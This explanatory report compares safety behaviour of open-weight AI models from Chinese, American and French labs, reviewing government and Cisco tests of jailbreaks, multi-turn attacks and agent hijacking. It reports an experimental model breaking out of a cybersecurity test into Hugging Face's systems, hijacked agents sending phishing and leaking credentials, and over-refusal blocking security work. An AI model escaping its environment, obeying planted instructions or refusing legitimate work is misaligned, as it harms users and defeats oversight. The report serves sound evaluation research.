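# Comparing the safety behaviour of open-weight AI models from labs in different countries

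## What is compared, and how safety behaviour is measured

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download and run. Weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model responds to an input. A closed model is available only through its developer's service or a host that the developer has licensed. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese labs, and most of the strongest closed ones come from American labs. The Chinese models have users well beyond China. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that in August 2026 seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight.

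As these models spread, researchers and governments have begun to ask whether safety behaviour depends on developer origin, meaning the country where the lab that made the model is based. For example, they ask whether a Chinese model will help with a cyberattack that an American one would refuse to assist, and whether it will answer honestly about Chinese politics. The answers depend heavily on which models a tester compares and what the tester measures.

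### What comes with a download

Someone who has a model's weights can run it outside the developer's app and adapt it to new uses (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025). The developer cannot see what that person asks or cut off their access. A release is also permanent, because other people can copy and redistribute published weights indefinitely (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025).

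Many people have the right to run a large open-weight model but lack the hardware. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, published the weights of its 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026 (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). The files take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), far more than an ordinary computer can load. The smaller Muse Spark Open, at 816 billion parameters, fits on two top-end desktop Macs, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Many people who use a large open-weight model therefore pay a hosting company to run it instead of downloading it.

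"Open-weight" also means less than "open source", a term that Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves for releases that include the training data and code. Such releases are rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the full data recipe. Outsiders can seldom tell from a release how a lab trained its model to be safe, so they have to test the model's behaviour.

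Developers protect their models at two levels. Model-level safeguards are refusals that the developer trains into the model's weights. System-level safeguards are filters and monitors that a provider runs around the model, such as a program that reads each request and blocks dangerous ones. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, describe how developers layer the two so that one can catch what the other misses. Someone who runs downloaded weights starts with only the model-level safeguards, because the filters and monitors stay on the provider's machines.

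People who download an open-weight model can usually remove its safety training, typically by fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on new examples. Researchers have tried to prevent this with "unlearning" techniques, but Bengio and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed them. Filtering dangerous material out of the original training data looks more robust. Some licences forbid harmful uses, but Özcan and colleagues doubt that developers can enforce these terms. They give the example of Meta's earlier models, which Chinese military researchers allegedly used despite an explicit ban.

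An endpoint is the service through which someone reaches a model, including any filters it adds. Meta lists seven outside platforms that offered Muse Spark Open on its release day. The weights may be identical on all seven while the filters differ, so a tester who reports only "Muse Spark Open" leaves out part of what they tested.

### Which labs release open weights in late 2026

A lab can offer downloadable and closed models under similar names, so checking whether a model is open takes some care. Upstage, a South Korean company, released Solar Pro 4 in August 2026, and the model-directory entry *Solar Pro 4* lists its licence as proprietary. Upstage's downloadable model is Solar Open 2, which is in the public repository *Solar-Open2-250B*. Other companies have already built on it, including Nota AI, whose *Solar Open2 250B — Nota INT4* is a compressed version.

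Whether Z.ai's GLM-5.3 counts as an open-weight model depends on the date. The article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the Chinese lab at first held back the weights because of the model's hacking skills. By October, Lambert had included it in a list of key open-weight models and linked to its licence.

American labs released few large open models in early 2026. Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on a survey by the model-hosting site Hugging Face, lists Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Inkling, from the startup Thinking Machines Lab, as exceptions among mostly smaller releases. Two more large models followed in October, when Meta released Muse Spark Open and the startup Reflection AI released Beam within a day of each other. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, writes that neither October model matched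 the top Chinese models on a widely used test of command-line work.

The main European lab is Mistral, in France. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Mistral first offered Mistral Large 4 as a preview, then trained it for three more weeks and published the weights on 29 October. According to Mozilla, a Swiss public consortium has gone further and released weights, data and training code together. It is less clear whether the German Kolibri-1 and the Canadian Command A Plus have public weights. Both appear, along with Nvidia's newer Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, in the comparison by Ozerov (2026) in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, but that list mixes open and closed models without marking which is which, so being on it doesn't show that a model's weights are public.

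The following models had public weights by the end of October 2026. The evidence for DeepSeek's model comes from Mistral, which names it among its open-weight rivals.

| Country | Lab | Model | Release and size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | July 2026; 2.8 trillion parameters | Lv |
| China | Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | Public by October 2026 | Lambert |
| China | DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Public by October 2026 | Mistral |
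| China | Alibaba | Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | Lambert |
| China | MiniMax | MiniMax M3 | Public by October 2026 | Lambert |
| United States | Meta | Muse Spark Open | October 2026; 816 billion | Meta |
| United States | Reflection AI | Beam | October 2026; 501 billion | Marshall |
| United States | Thinking Machines Lab | Inkling | Public by July 2026; 952 billion | Wallstreetcn |
| United States | Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Public by July 2026; 561 billion | Wallstreetcn |
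| United States | Google | Gemma 4 | Public by October 2026 | Lambert |
| France | Mistral | Mistral Large 4 | October 2026; 1 trillion | Stanciuc |
| South Korea | Upstage | Solar Open 2 | Public in 2026; 250 billion | Upstage |

### Four behaviours, and how testers count them

The simplest test is to ask for something harmful in plain words and see whether the model declines. The refusal rate is the share of requests it declines. A high rate on harmful requests is good, but a model can achieve that by declining anything that sounds alarming, so careful testers also measure over-refusal, which is declining harmless requests.

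Over-refusal can hinder legitimate security work. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall recounts that Hugging Face first tried to investigate using commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code because of their safety restrictions. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model for the work instead.

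Resistance to jailbreaks is a different property. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request that gets a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse, for instance by presenting it as a scene in a novel. Testers report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks that get the model to give the forbidden output. Single-turn tests send one message, while multi-turn tests continue over a conversation, so the attacker can start with innocent requests and work up to the real one. Agents, which are models that use tools and act on a user's behalf, are also vulnerable to agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, so that it works for the attacker instead of the user.

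Uplift is how much a model increases a person's ability to cause serious harm, such as by making a biological weapon. In principle, measuring it requires two groups. If 10 of 50 people complete a task unaided and 16 of 50 complete it with the model's help, the uplift is 12 percentage points. For an open-weight model, capability matters at least as much as how often it refuses, because a strong model that nearly always refuses may give a lot of uplift once somebody has removed the refusals, while a weak model may give none even if it never refuses.

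Political censorship means refusing, shortening or falsifying answers on topics that a government restricts. Ozerov found that most recent Chinese models rarely refuse political questions and often endorse official positions instead, so counting refusals measures only part of the censorship. Refusing to discuss a restricted topic such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings counts against a model, whereas refusing to explain a nerve agent counts in its favour.

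A hypothetical example shows how the first measures can give different results. A tester has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, some with alarming wording ("how do I kill a frozen program?"). The tester sends all 200 to two models, then sends the 100 harmful ones again, each wrapped in a jailbreak.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, asked plainly | 95 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
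| Harmless requests refused | 30 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Harmful requests answered under a jailbreak | 60 of 100 | 25 of 100 |

Model A has a refusal rate of 95%, an over-refusal rate of 30% and an attack success rate of 60%. Model B scores 80%, 2% and 25%. A looks safer on plain harmful requests, but B is much safer against jailbreaks and refuses far fewer harmless requests. This can happen when A has learned to react to suspicious words, which a jailbreak can avoid, while B has learned to respond more to the purpose of a request.

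The result also depends on the denominator. Model B answered 20 of the harmful requests without any jailbreak. If those 20 are among the 25 that it answered under attack, the jailbreak added only 5 answers out of the 80 requests that B had first refused, or about 6%. The same calculation for A gives 55 out of 95, or 58%. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but figures from one are not comparable with figures from the other.

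The number of tries matters even more. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers who get ten attempts at slipping malicious instructions past a model succeed about half the time. If each attempt had the same independent chance p of success, then 1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.5, which makes p about 7%. A tester who allowed one attempt could therefore truthfully report 7% for the same model that another tester, allowing ten, reported at 50%. Real attempts are not independent, so the 7% is only a rough estimate.

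Developers tend to publish only the more flattering of these results. Mistral reports that Mistral Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, averaged over three public test sets. It also says the model does legitimate security work "without unnecessary refusals", but gives no over-refusal rate to support the claim.

### Why a simple comparison misleads

Suppose a tester downloads Kimi K3, runs it on rented machines, and sends the same harmful requests to it and to Claude Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's own service. The American model refuses more of them. The two set-ups differ in at least four ways: country, openness, size, and the filters around the models. Anthropic's filters, for example, may have stopped requests that Claude alone would have answered. The result is useful to someone choosing between the two set-ups, but it doesn't show that Chinese models are less safe, because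 it doesn't isolate the effect of country.

The decision to release a model's weights can also change how the lab trains it, sometimes for the better. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because its weights would be public.

Comparing open models with each other removes part of the problem. Mistral did this with its hacking requests and measured refusal rates of 94% for Kimi K3, 87% for GLM-5.3 and 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all Chinese, against 84% for a 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4. The Chinese models' rates fall on both sides of the American model's, and the spread among them is far wider than any gap between the countries. This is limited evidence, because one company tested its competitors on one kind of harm and the models still differ in size, but it shows how easily a national ranking can disappear when closed models are excluded. The tests by CAISI,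 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and UK AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, call for the same caution because their results depend heavily on which comparison models the testers chose.

Even developer origin is hard to assign when a lab builds on a model from another country. Most American open releases above 100 billion parameters in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations or conversions of Chinese models, according to a Hugging Face survey described by Wallstreetcn. Some years earlier, many Chinese labs built on Meta's Llama, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. A fine-tuned model may keep some of its base model's refusals and politics.

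### Three explanations

Where a difference between countries survives a fair comparison, there are three main candidates to explain it.

- **Regulation:** labs train their models to do what the law at home demands, which predicts that labs in one country will resemble each other, and that Chinese models will be strict about the political content that Chinese rules cover and looser about dangers that the rules neglect.
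- **Compute scarcity:** US export controls leave Chinese labs short of advanced chips and they spend what computing power they have on capability, which predicts that safeguards will follow a lab's resources, so that a rich Chinese company does better than a poor one and a poor Western lab does badly too.
- **Lab priorities:** each company decides for itself how much effort safety deserves, which predicts wide differences between labs that share a government and have similar resources.

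Bengio and colleagues listed twelve companies that had published or announced frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models by November 2025. The list includes American companies, Naver of South Korea and Cohere of Canada, but no Chinese companies. Any of the three explanations could account for their absence. But the French company Mistral is also missing, and Z.ai, one of the absent Chinese companies, later delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the risk of misuse.

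## Tests by the US and British governments

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*, this was the first comprehensive government comparison of DeepSeek with the leading American models. In July 2026 CAISI followed with an assessment of GLM-5.2, an earlier version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. UK AISI has developed attacks and run tests jointly with CAISI, and has published its own results on Chinese open-weight models.

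### DeepSeek against four American models

CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4), according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Of the American models, only gpt-oss has public weights.

In its jailbreak test, CAISI combined overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreak. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, answered 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, gives ranges of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the US models on requests such as help with phishing and malware. Gaps this wide are unlikely to come from chance or from an odd choice of requests. But well-known jailbreaks are the easiest for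 developers to train a model to resist, so the 8% doesn't show how well the US models would resist a new one.

In the hijacking test, the models acted as agents in a simulated office. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those based on US frontier models to follow an attacker's planted instructions. Some hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware or gave away login credentials. A ratio of 12 could mean 12% against 1% or 96% against 8%, but results for single tasks give some idea of the scale. Ticong reports that R1 tried to pass on two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for US models. On another task, V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts and the leading US model in none, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

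Of the American models tested, gpt-oss is the most useful for comparing models by country of origin, because its weights are public, like DeepSeek's. CAISI's full evaluation found that gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. Under the jailbreak, the DeepSeek models helped with a majority of the malicious requests and gpt-oss did not. Public weights alone therefore can't explain why the DeepSeek models were so easy to hijack and jailbreak.

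The hijacking evidence is weaker. CAISI's "frontier" comparison models were GPT-5 and Opus 4, both closed, so the 12-fold gap does not include gpt-oss. The phrase "matched or exceeded" also allows for a tie, so the gap between the open-weight models could be far smaller than 12-fold. And one model from OpenAI, one of the richest American labs, cannot represent all American open-weight models.

Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, calls the larger version of gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak". Hartford makes "uncensored" open-weight models and so has experience getting around refusals, but the essay gives no test results. Hartford and CAISI could both be right, since a model can resist one common jailbreak but not others.

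It is also unclear how much the closed models' filters affected the 2025 results. Ticong writes that CAISI ran all the models from local copies of their weights. That is plausible for DeepSeek and gpt-oss, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4. CAISI presumably used those two through a hosted service, where filters may have blocked some requests before the model answered.

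### How attacks and comparison models change the result

CAISI had already shown how much a hijacking score depends on the attacks used. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that was then among the best models at resisting hijacking. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. Staff from CAISI and UK AISI then designed new attacks for this model on one set of tasks and tested them on a separate set. The best new attack worked 81% of the time.

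Repeated tries also raised the average success rate on five malicious tasks, from 57% with one try to 80% with 25. If every try at every task had an independent 57% chance, 25 tries would almost always succeed, so the 80% figure shows that tries succeeded far less often on some tasks than on others. An average can therefore hide a task on which the agent is nearly always vulnerable, which may be the most harmful one.

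The choice of comparison models also matters, and a public competition in which both institutes took part gives some idea of how much. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how 464 people tried to hijack 13 models across 41 scenarios. For an attack to count as successful, the agent had to carry out the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, give the user no sign of it in its final response. About 272,000 attempts produced 8,648 successes, or roughly 3%.

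The lowest attack success rate was 0.5%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and the highest was 8.5%, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both are closed American models. Models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba fell in between. Attacks succeeded 17 times as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro as against Opus 4.5, a larger ratio than CAISI had found between DeepSeek and the US frontier models. The two ratios come from different tests, but the spread among American companies shows why "US frontier models" is too broad a label for GPT-5 and Opus 4. The national gap might well have been smaller if CAISI had included Gemini 2.5 Pro in its 2025 hijacking test.

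The competition wasn't a controlled experiment either. Contestants chose which anonymised models to attack, and a few skilled people carried out a large share of the successful attacks. Dziemian and colleagues also switched off extended reasoning for most models but left it on for three, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants knew more about each agent's task than a real attacker usually would, so the rates don't predict how often hijacking happens in practice.

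There is some evidence that the closed models were harder to hijack. The organisers found 95 attacks that worked against Alibaba's Qwen and failed against every closed model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones. But contestants found at least one successful attack against every model, and the more capable models were not consistently safer.

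### The assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) has more detail on safeguards and a less one-sided result. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models in the comparison and ran them on servers it rented. It ran five tests of refusals and hijacking on GLM-5.2.

| Test | What CAISI did | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious hacking requests | 30 requests, asked plainly and then with the best of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most of them both ways |
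| Exploit development | 10 tasks, each allowing up to 300 messages | Refused none |
| Sensitive biology questions | Asked plainly and with public jailbreaks | Answered more than US models, fewer than other Chinese models |
| Public hijacking attacks | Best of 31 attacks, over four malicious tasks and three channels | Never hijacked |
| Tailored hijacking attacks | Automated search on one task and one channel, repeated five times | Held out longer than other open-weight models, less long than US closed models |

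CAISI stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose in each hacking request, because much hacking knowledge is also useful to defenders and a request without a stated purpose might deserve an answer. It selected the most effective jailbreak for each model separately, so a developer could not score well just by training against one famous jailbreak. It also measured how much relevant detail the answers contained, since a model may agree to help and then write something useless. The jailbreak that worked best on GLM-5.2 tended to make its answers less detailed.

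The test has only 30 requests, so each answer changes the score by more than three percentage points. It can therefore distinguish a model that usually refuses from one that usually complies, but not two models with similar refusal rates.

GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-development tasks. In these tasks, the model worked as an agent, using tools over many messages to build an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) for a known flaw in a web browser component. The sample is small, and the result is statistically compatible with an underlying refusal rate of up to about 26%, but it is far from the model's behaviour on the 30 requests. CAISI concludes that GLM-5.2's safeguards don't fully prevent help with attacks when the request isn't openly malicious. The model may be reacting mainly to alarming wording.

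It is harder to say whether the model should have refused, since security researchers also build exploits to show that a flaw needs fixing. Neither of CAISI's two sets of safeguard requests measures over-refusal, so the assessment can show how much a model will help with but not whether it refuses the right requests. The biology results are also limited, because they measure whether a model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answer was correct.

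British testing also found weak safeguards against hacking. When UK AISI ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro through simulated attacks, its testers' work was "largely unimpeded by safeguards", according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but its refusals were inconsistent and the testers got past them easily. UK AISI was measuring hacking ability rather than refusals, so there is no comparable refusal rate for closed models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not refuse exploit development either, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

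GLM-5.2 did well in the hijacking test that used public attacks. CAISI hid instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, and chose the most effective attack for each combination of model, task and channel. It chose the attacks on one set of scenarios and measured their success on another, so a lucky result during selection could not inflate the final score. But all 31 attacks were already public, and the experiments on Claude 3.5 Sonnet show how far a good score against known attacks can fall when someone designs an attack for one model. The automated search is closer to a test of such tailored attacks, but it covered only one task and one channel, so its ranking, which placed GLM-5.2 between the other open-weight models and the US closed ones, is tentative.

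These results and the 94% from 2025 can't show whether Chinese models improved within a year, because the lab, the requests and the jailbreaks all differed between the two tests. But GLM-5.2 refused most malicious hacking requests even under the most effective of 30 jailbreaks, which is evidence against treating R1-0528's behaviour as typical of Chinese models.

### Filters on one side only

In the 2026 tests of refusals and hijacking, the American closed models (three versions of Opus, and GPT-5.5) ran with the same system-level safeguards that the public gets, including any filters the developer had set up for particular subjects. CAISI ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 without added filters, to match what people get when they host the models themselves.

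Suppose a model's training makes it refuse 80 of 100 harmful requests, and a filter blocks 15 of the remaining 20. The model then answers 5 requests with the filter and 20 without it. A tester who ran one copy each way would find that the unfiltered copy answered four times as many harmful requests, even though both copies had the same weights.

CAISI's capability tests suggest that this is a real problem for the exploit-development comparison. It ran those tests on versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the system-level safeguards off and the trained refusals still active. Both got further in building exploits than GLM-5.2, so their trained refusals can't have prevented much of that work. The filters are probably what blocks many of these tasks in the public versions, and an American company that released the same weights for download would lose that protection.

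CAISI's results are still useful to, for example, a hospital choosing between a self-hosted copy of GLM-5.2 and a subscription to Opus 4.8. They show how each option, including any filters, would behave if the hospital added no filters of its own. They don't cover using GLM-5.2 through Z.ai or another host, and CAISI warns that tests through those services could give different results, especially on safeguards and security.

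Even the self-hosting figures understate the risk of misuse, because CAISI tested no models whose refusals had been removed. It therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models. Hijacking is different because the intended victim is the person running the model, who has good reason to keep its defences. GLM-5.2's resistance to planted instructions can therefore protect people long after release, but its refusals don't protect the public from anyone who removes them. A business can also add defences, such as the separate model that Hartford recommends for screening requests and responses.

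The 2026 safeguard and hijacking tests can't isolate the effect of country, because the named American models are all closed and filtered and the Chinese models are all open-weight and unfiltered. Without an American open-weight model or a Chinese closed one, no statistical adjustment can separate the effects of origin, openness and filtering. The 2025 evaluation was better designed in this respect because it included gpt-oss, an American open-weight model. CAISI could also have run the safeguard tests on the unfiltered American versions it already used for the capability tests. That would have removed the filters from the comparison, though not the other differences between the models.

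The fairest comparison in the assessment is among the Chinese models, which all ran from downloaded weights without added filters. GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the others and appeared more resistant to jailbreaks and hijacking. Neither nationality nor filtering can explain these differences between labs.

### The objection to CAISI's mandate

Critics also doubt that CAISI is a neutral judge. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to study leading Chinese models and publish evaluations of them. Its wider tasks include assessing the capabilities of "adversary AI systems" and possible "malign foreign influence" from their use. In NIST's announcement of the DeepSeek findings, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the work "a groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".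 Representative Darin LaHood soon told Axios he hoped the evaluation would win support for a bill banning DeepSeek from government devices.

Hartford calls the evaluation a "hit piece" meant to protect American companies. In the essay, Hartford objects that CAISI used private tests outsiders can't reproduce, left out open-weight models such as Llama and Mistral, and ignored older American models that may have been just as easy to jailbreak. Hartford also accuses NIST of failing to distinguish between DeepSeek's own app, downloaded weights and copies run by other hosts, which carry different risks.

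Some of Hartford's criticism is wrong or overstated. Hartford says CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, but the comparison included gpt-oss. Hartford also accepts that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak than heavily safety-trained American ones, and attributes this to lower spending on safety training. So Hartford mostly disagrees with CAISI about what the jailbreak result means and why the government publicised it.

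CAISI's later work also suggests that it does not only look for faults in Chinese models. CAISI (2026) summarised GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security as "mixed" and reported both strengths and weaknesses. When it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026, CAISI (2026) committed to its benchmarks in advance so that it could not choose them based on the results. It found the Chinese model cheaper to use than the most comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks, whereas its 2025 cost comparison had favoured an American model.

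The charge of secrecy is partly right. CAISI has published the number of hacking requests, how it chose attacks and which models had filters. It has also released its improvements to AgentDojo, the public hijacking test it used on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Outsiders can therefore criticise the design in detail and see which endpoints the GLM-5.2 results cover. But the requests themselves and the scenarios in its newer hijacking test remain private, so outsiders cannot rerun the tests on models that CAISI left out. There are good reasons for keeping them private, since developers could train their models on published questions and some of the biology questions are sensitive in themselves.

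The mandate probably affects which models CAISI tests more than how it scores them. It directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, which use American models as the standard for comparison. The strongest American models are closed, so the comparison between countries can be unfair even if each model is tested fairly. CAISI could correct much of this by running the same private tests on American and European open-weight models such as Muse Spark Open and Mistral Large 4.

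## Automated attack tests on models from China, the United States and France

*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco, an American networking company that also sells AI security products, used the same automated tool to attack three Chinese models, four American ones and one French one. All were open-weight, so Cisco avoided much of the problem with CAISI's 2026 comparison, which tested unfiltered downloads of Chinese models against filtered American services.

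### Eight open-weight models under attack

In the single-turn test, Cisco sent each model 1,024 prompts drawn at random from a private collection. In the multi-turn test, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the attacker's messages and adapted them to each reply. It worked from 96 harmful goals and five conversational strategies, and conversations averaged five to ten turns. GPT-3.5 Turbo then judged whether the attack had succeeded, which meant that the tested model had produced harmful content, revealed information it should have kept private or otherwise got around its built-in restrictions.

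| Model | Country | Single-turn attack success | Multi-turn attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | France | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Meta Llama 3.3-70B | United States | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | China | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | China | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | United States | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) GLM-4.5-Air | China | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| OpenAI gpt-oss-20b | United States | 6.4% | 39.7% |
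| Google Gemma-3-1B | United States | 15.3% | 25.9% |

Attacks on every model succeeded more often in conversations than in single messages. The average success rate rose from 13.1% to 64.2%. Phi-4's rate rose more than eightfold, and Gemma's rose by about 70%.

The models fall into two groups in the multi-turn results. Attacks succeeded at least 79% of the time against the four most vulnerable models, which are French, American and Chinese, and at most 54% of the time against the other four, three American and one Chinese. The split held for every attack strategy, with success rates of at least 71% against each model in the first group and at most 61% against each model in the second.

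CAISI's 2025 evaluation also included DeepSeek V3.1 and a version of gpt-oss. CAISI and Cisco both found gpt-oss harder to jailbreak than V3.1, but their success rates were very different. CAISI's jailbreak worked at least 94% of the time against the DeepSeek models, while Cisco's single-message attacks worked only 18% of the time against V3.1. This is probably because CAISI used one effective jailbreak, while Cisco averaged over a random mix of strong and weak attacks.

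### The gap between country averages

Giving each model equal weight produces these averages:

| Group | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Three Chinese models | 12.7% | 71.4% |
| Four American models | 11.2% | 51.7% |
| American models without Gemma-3-1B | 9.8% | 60.3% |
| One French model | 22.0% | 92.8% |

In the single-turn test, the Chinese and American averages differ by 1.5 percentage points, which is too little to mean much because sampling error alone gives each model's rate a margin of roughly two points. In the multi-turn test, the Chinese average is 19.7 points higher, a difference that would matter if it held for Chinese and American models in general.

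The gap depends heavily on which models Cisco included. Leaving out Gemma-3-1B shrinks it to 11.1 points, while leaving out the Llama model instead widens it to 31.5 points. It is reasonable to exclude Gemma because it has only one billion parameters, against Llama's 70 billion, and few people would choose it for demanding work. There is no comparable reason to exclude Llama. Still, because removing one model can nearly halve the gap, the result is a weak basis for a claim about two countries.

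The rates also differ more within each country than between the two countries. The American rates run from 25.9% to 87.0%, a range of 61 points, and the Chinese rates from 48.4% to 86.2%, a range of 38 points.

Chance could easily produce a gap of this size. There are 35 ways to label three of the seven Chinese and American models "Chinese", regardless of their real origins. In 7 of these, including the real one, the "Chinese" group does at least 19.7 points worse than the other four models, and in another 5 it does at least 19.7 points better. Random labels would therefore give a gap this large, in one direction or the other, about a third of the time.

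This doesn't show that the countries are equal, because seven models are too few to detect even a fairly large difference. If models within each country continued to vary as much as they do here, a tester would need about two dozen from each country to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 20 points. Few countries have that many independent labs releasing serious open-weight models, and several models from one lab would not count as separate evidence because they tend to share training methods.

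Eight models are still enough to disprove sweeping claims. Llama was as vulnerable to these attacks as Qwen, so an American open-weight model isn't necessarily safer than a Chinese one. GLM-4.5-Air did slightly better than Phi-4 and far better than Llama, so Chinese labs can release models that resist this kind of attack about as well as some American ones. Chang and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to individual labs' priorities.

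France has only one model in the test, so its 92.8% average is the result for Mistral Large-2 alone. That model came out in July 2024, before any of the other seven, and Mistral's documentation said that it "does not have any moderation mechanisms". The result is good evidence about that release but weak evidence about French models in 2026. Age explains only part of the differences between models, since DeepSeek V3.1 and gpt-oss-20b both came out in August 2025 and their multi-turn rates are 40 points apart.

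### An old model as attacker and judge

GPT-3.5 Turbo was an old and fairly weak model when Cisco used it. A stronger attacker would probably have succeeded more often, perhaps especially against the models that did well. GPT-3.5 Turbo could also have made mistakes in either direction as a judge, such as counting a vague or useless answer as harmful. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the results may include false positives and false negatives, and that repeating the test might give different figures.

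The judge's mistakes could also affect some models more than others. Gemma-3-1B was the most resistant model in conversation but middling against single messages. One class of single-message attack succeeded against it 34% of the time, nearly as often as against Mistral Large-2 (36%) and far more often than against gpt-oss-20b (5%). Chang and colleagues attribute its resistance in conversation to Google's emphasis on safety. But such a small model may also lose track of a long conversation and give a muddled answer that the judge counts as a failed attack. If so, the best multi-turn score in the table partly reflects low ability. The study has no capability measure that could test this explanation.

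The number of conversations is unclear too. Cisco reports 499 "across all models", or about 62 per model, which would give a margin of error of up to 12 points. But it also reports a 94.78% success rate for a single strategy against Mistral, which requires at least 115 conversations. The true margins are probably smaller than 12 points, and the two groups of models would remain distinct even at 12.

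Cisco reached some models through hosted services and ran others itself, but it did not list which, and it treated any existing filters as unknown. A host's filter might therefore have improved one model's results and not another's. This is a smaller problem than in CAISI's 2026 comparison, but it could still explain part of a gap between two models.

Cisco ran the tests with a product it sells, and its paper recommends that organisations buy "advanced AI security solutions". It therefore has a commercial reason to choose attacks that make models look vulnerable, but no obvious reason to make Chinese models look worse than American ones. This casts more doubt on how high the reported rates are than on how the models rank. Outsiders can't check either, because the prompts are private.

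The rates also combine very different harms. Cisco's prompts covered 102 kinds of threat, including misinformation and malicious code, and each successful attack counted equally. A model could do well on average and still help with something very dangerous. Cisco also did not measure over-refusal. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a newer index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and includes a test of whether refusals hold up under common attacks.

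### Closed American models differ just as much

In May 2026 Cisco published a second study, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), which tested 15 closed models from five American companies. It used 2,006 single-turn prompts per model and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total.

| Closed model | Company | Multi-turn attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | xAI | 88.3% |
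| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | xAI | 43.5% |
| Nova Micro | Amazon | 30.9% |
| Nova Lite | Amazon | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 16.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 13.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 13.4% |
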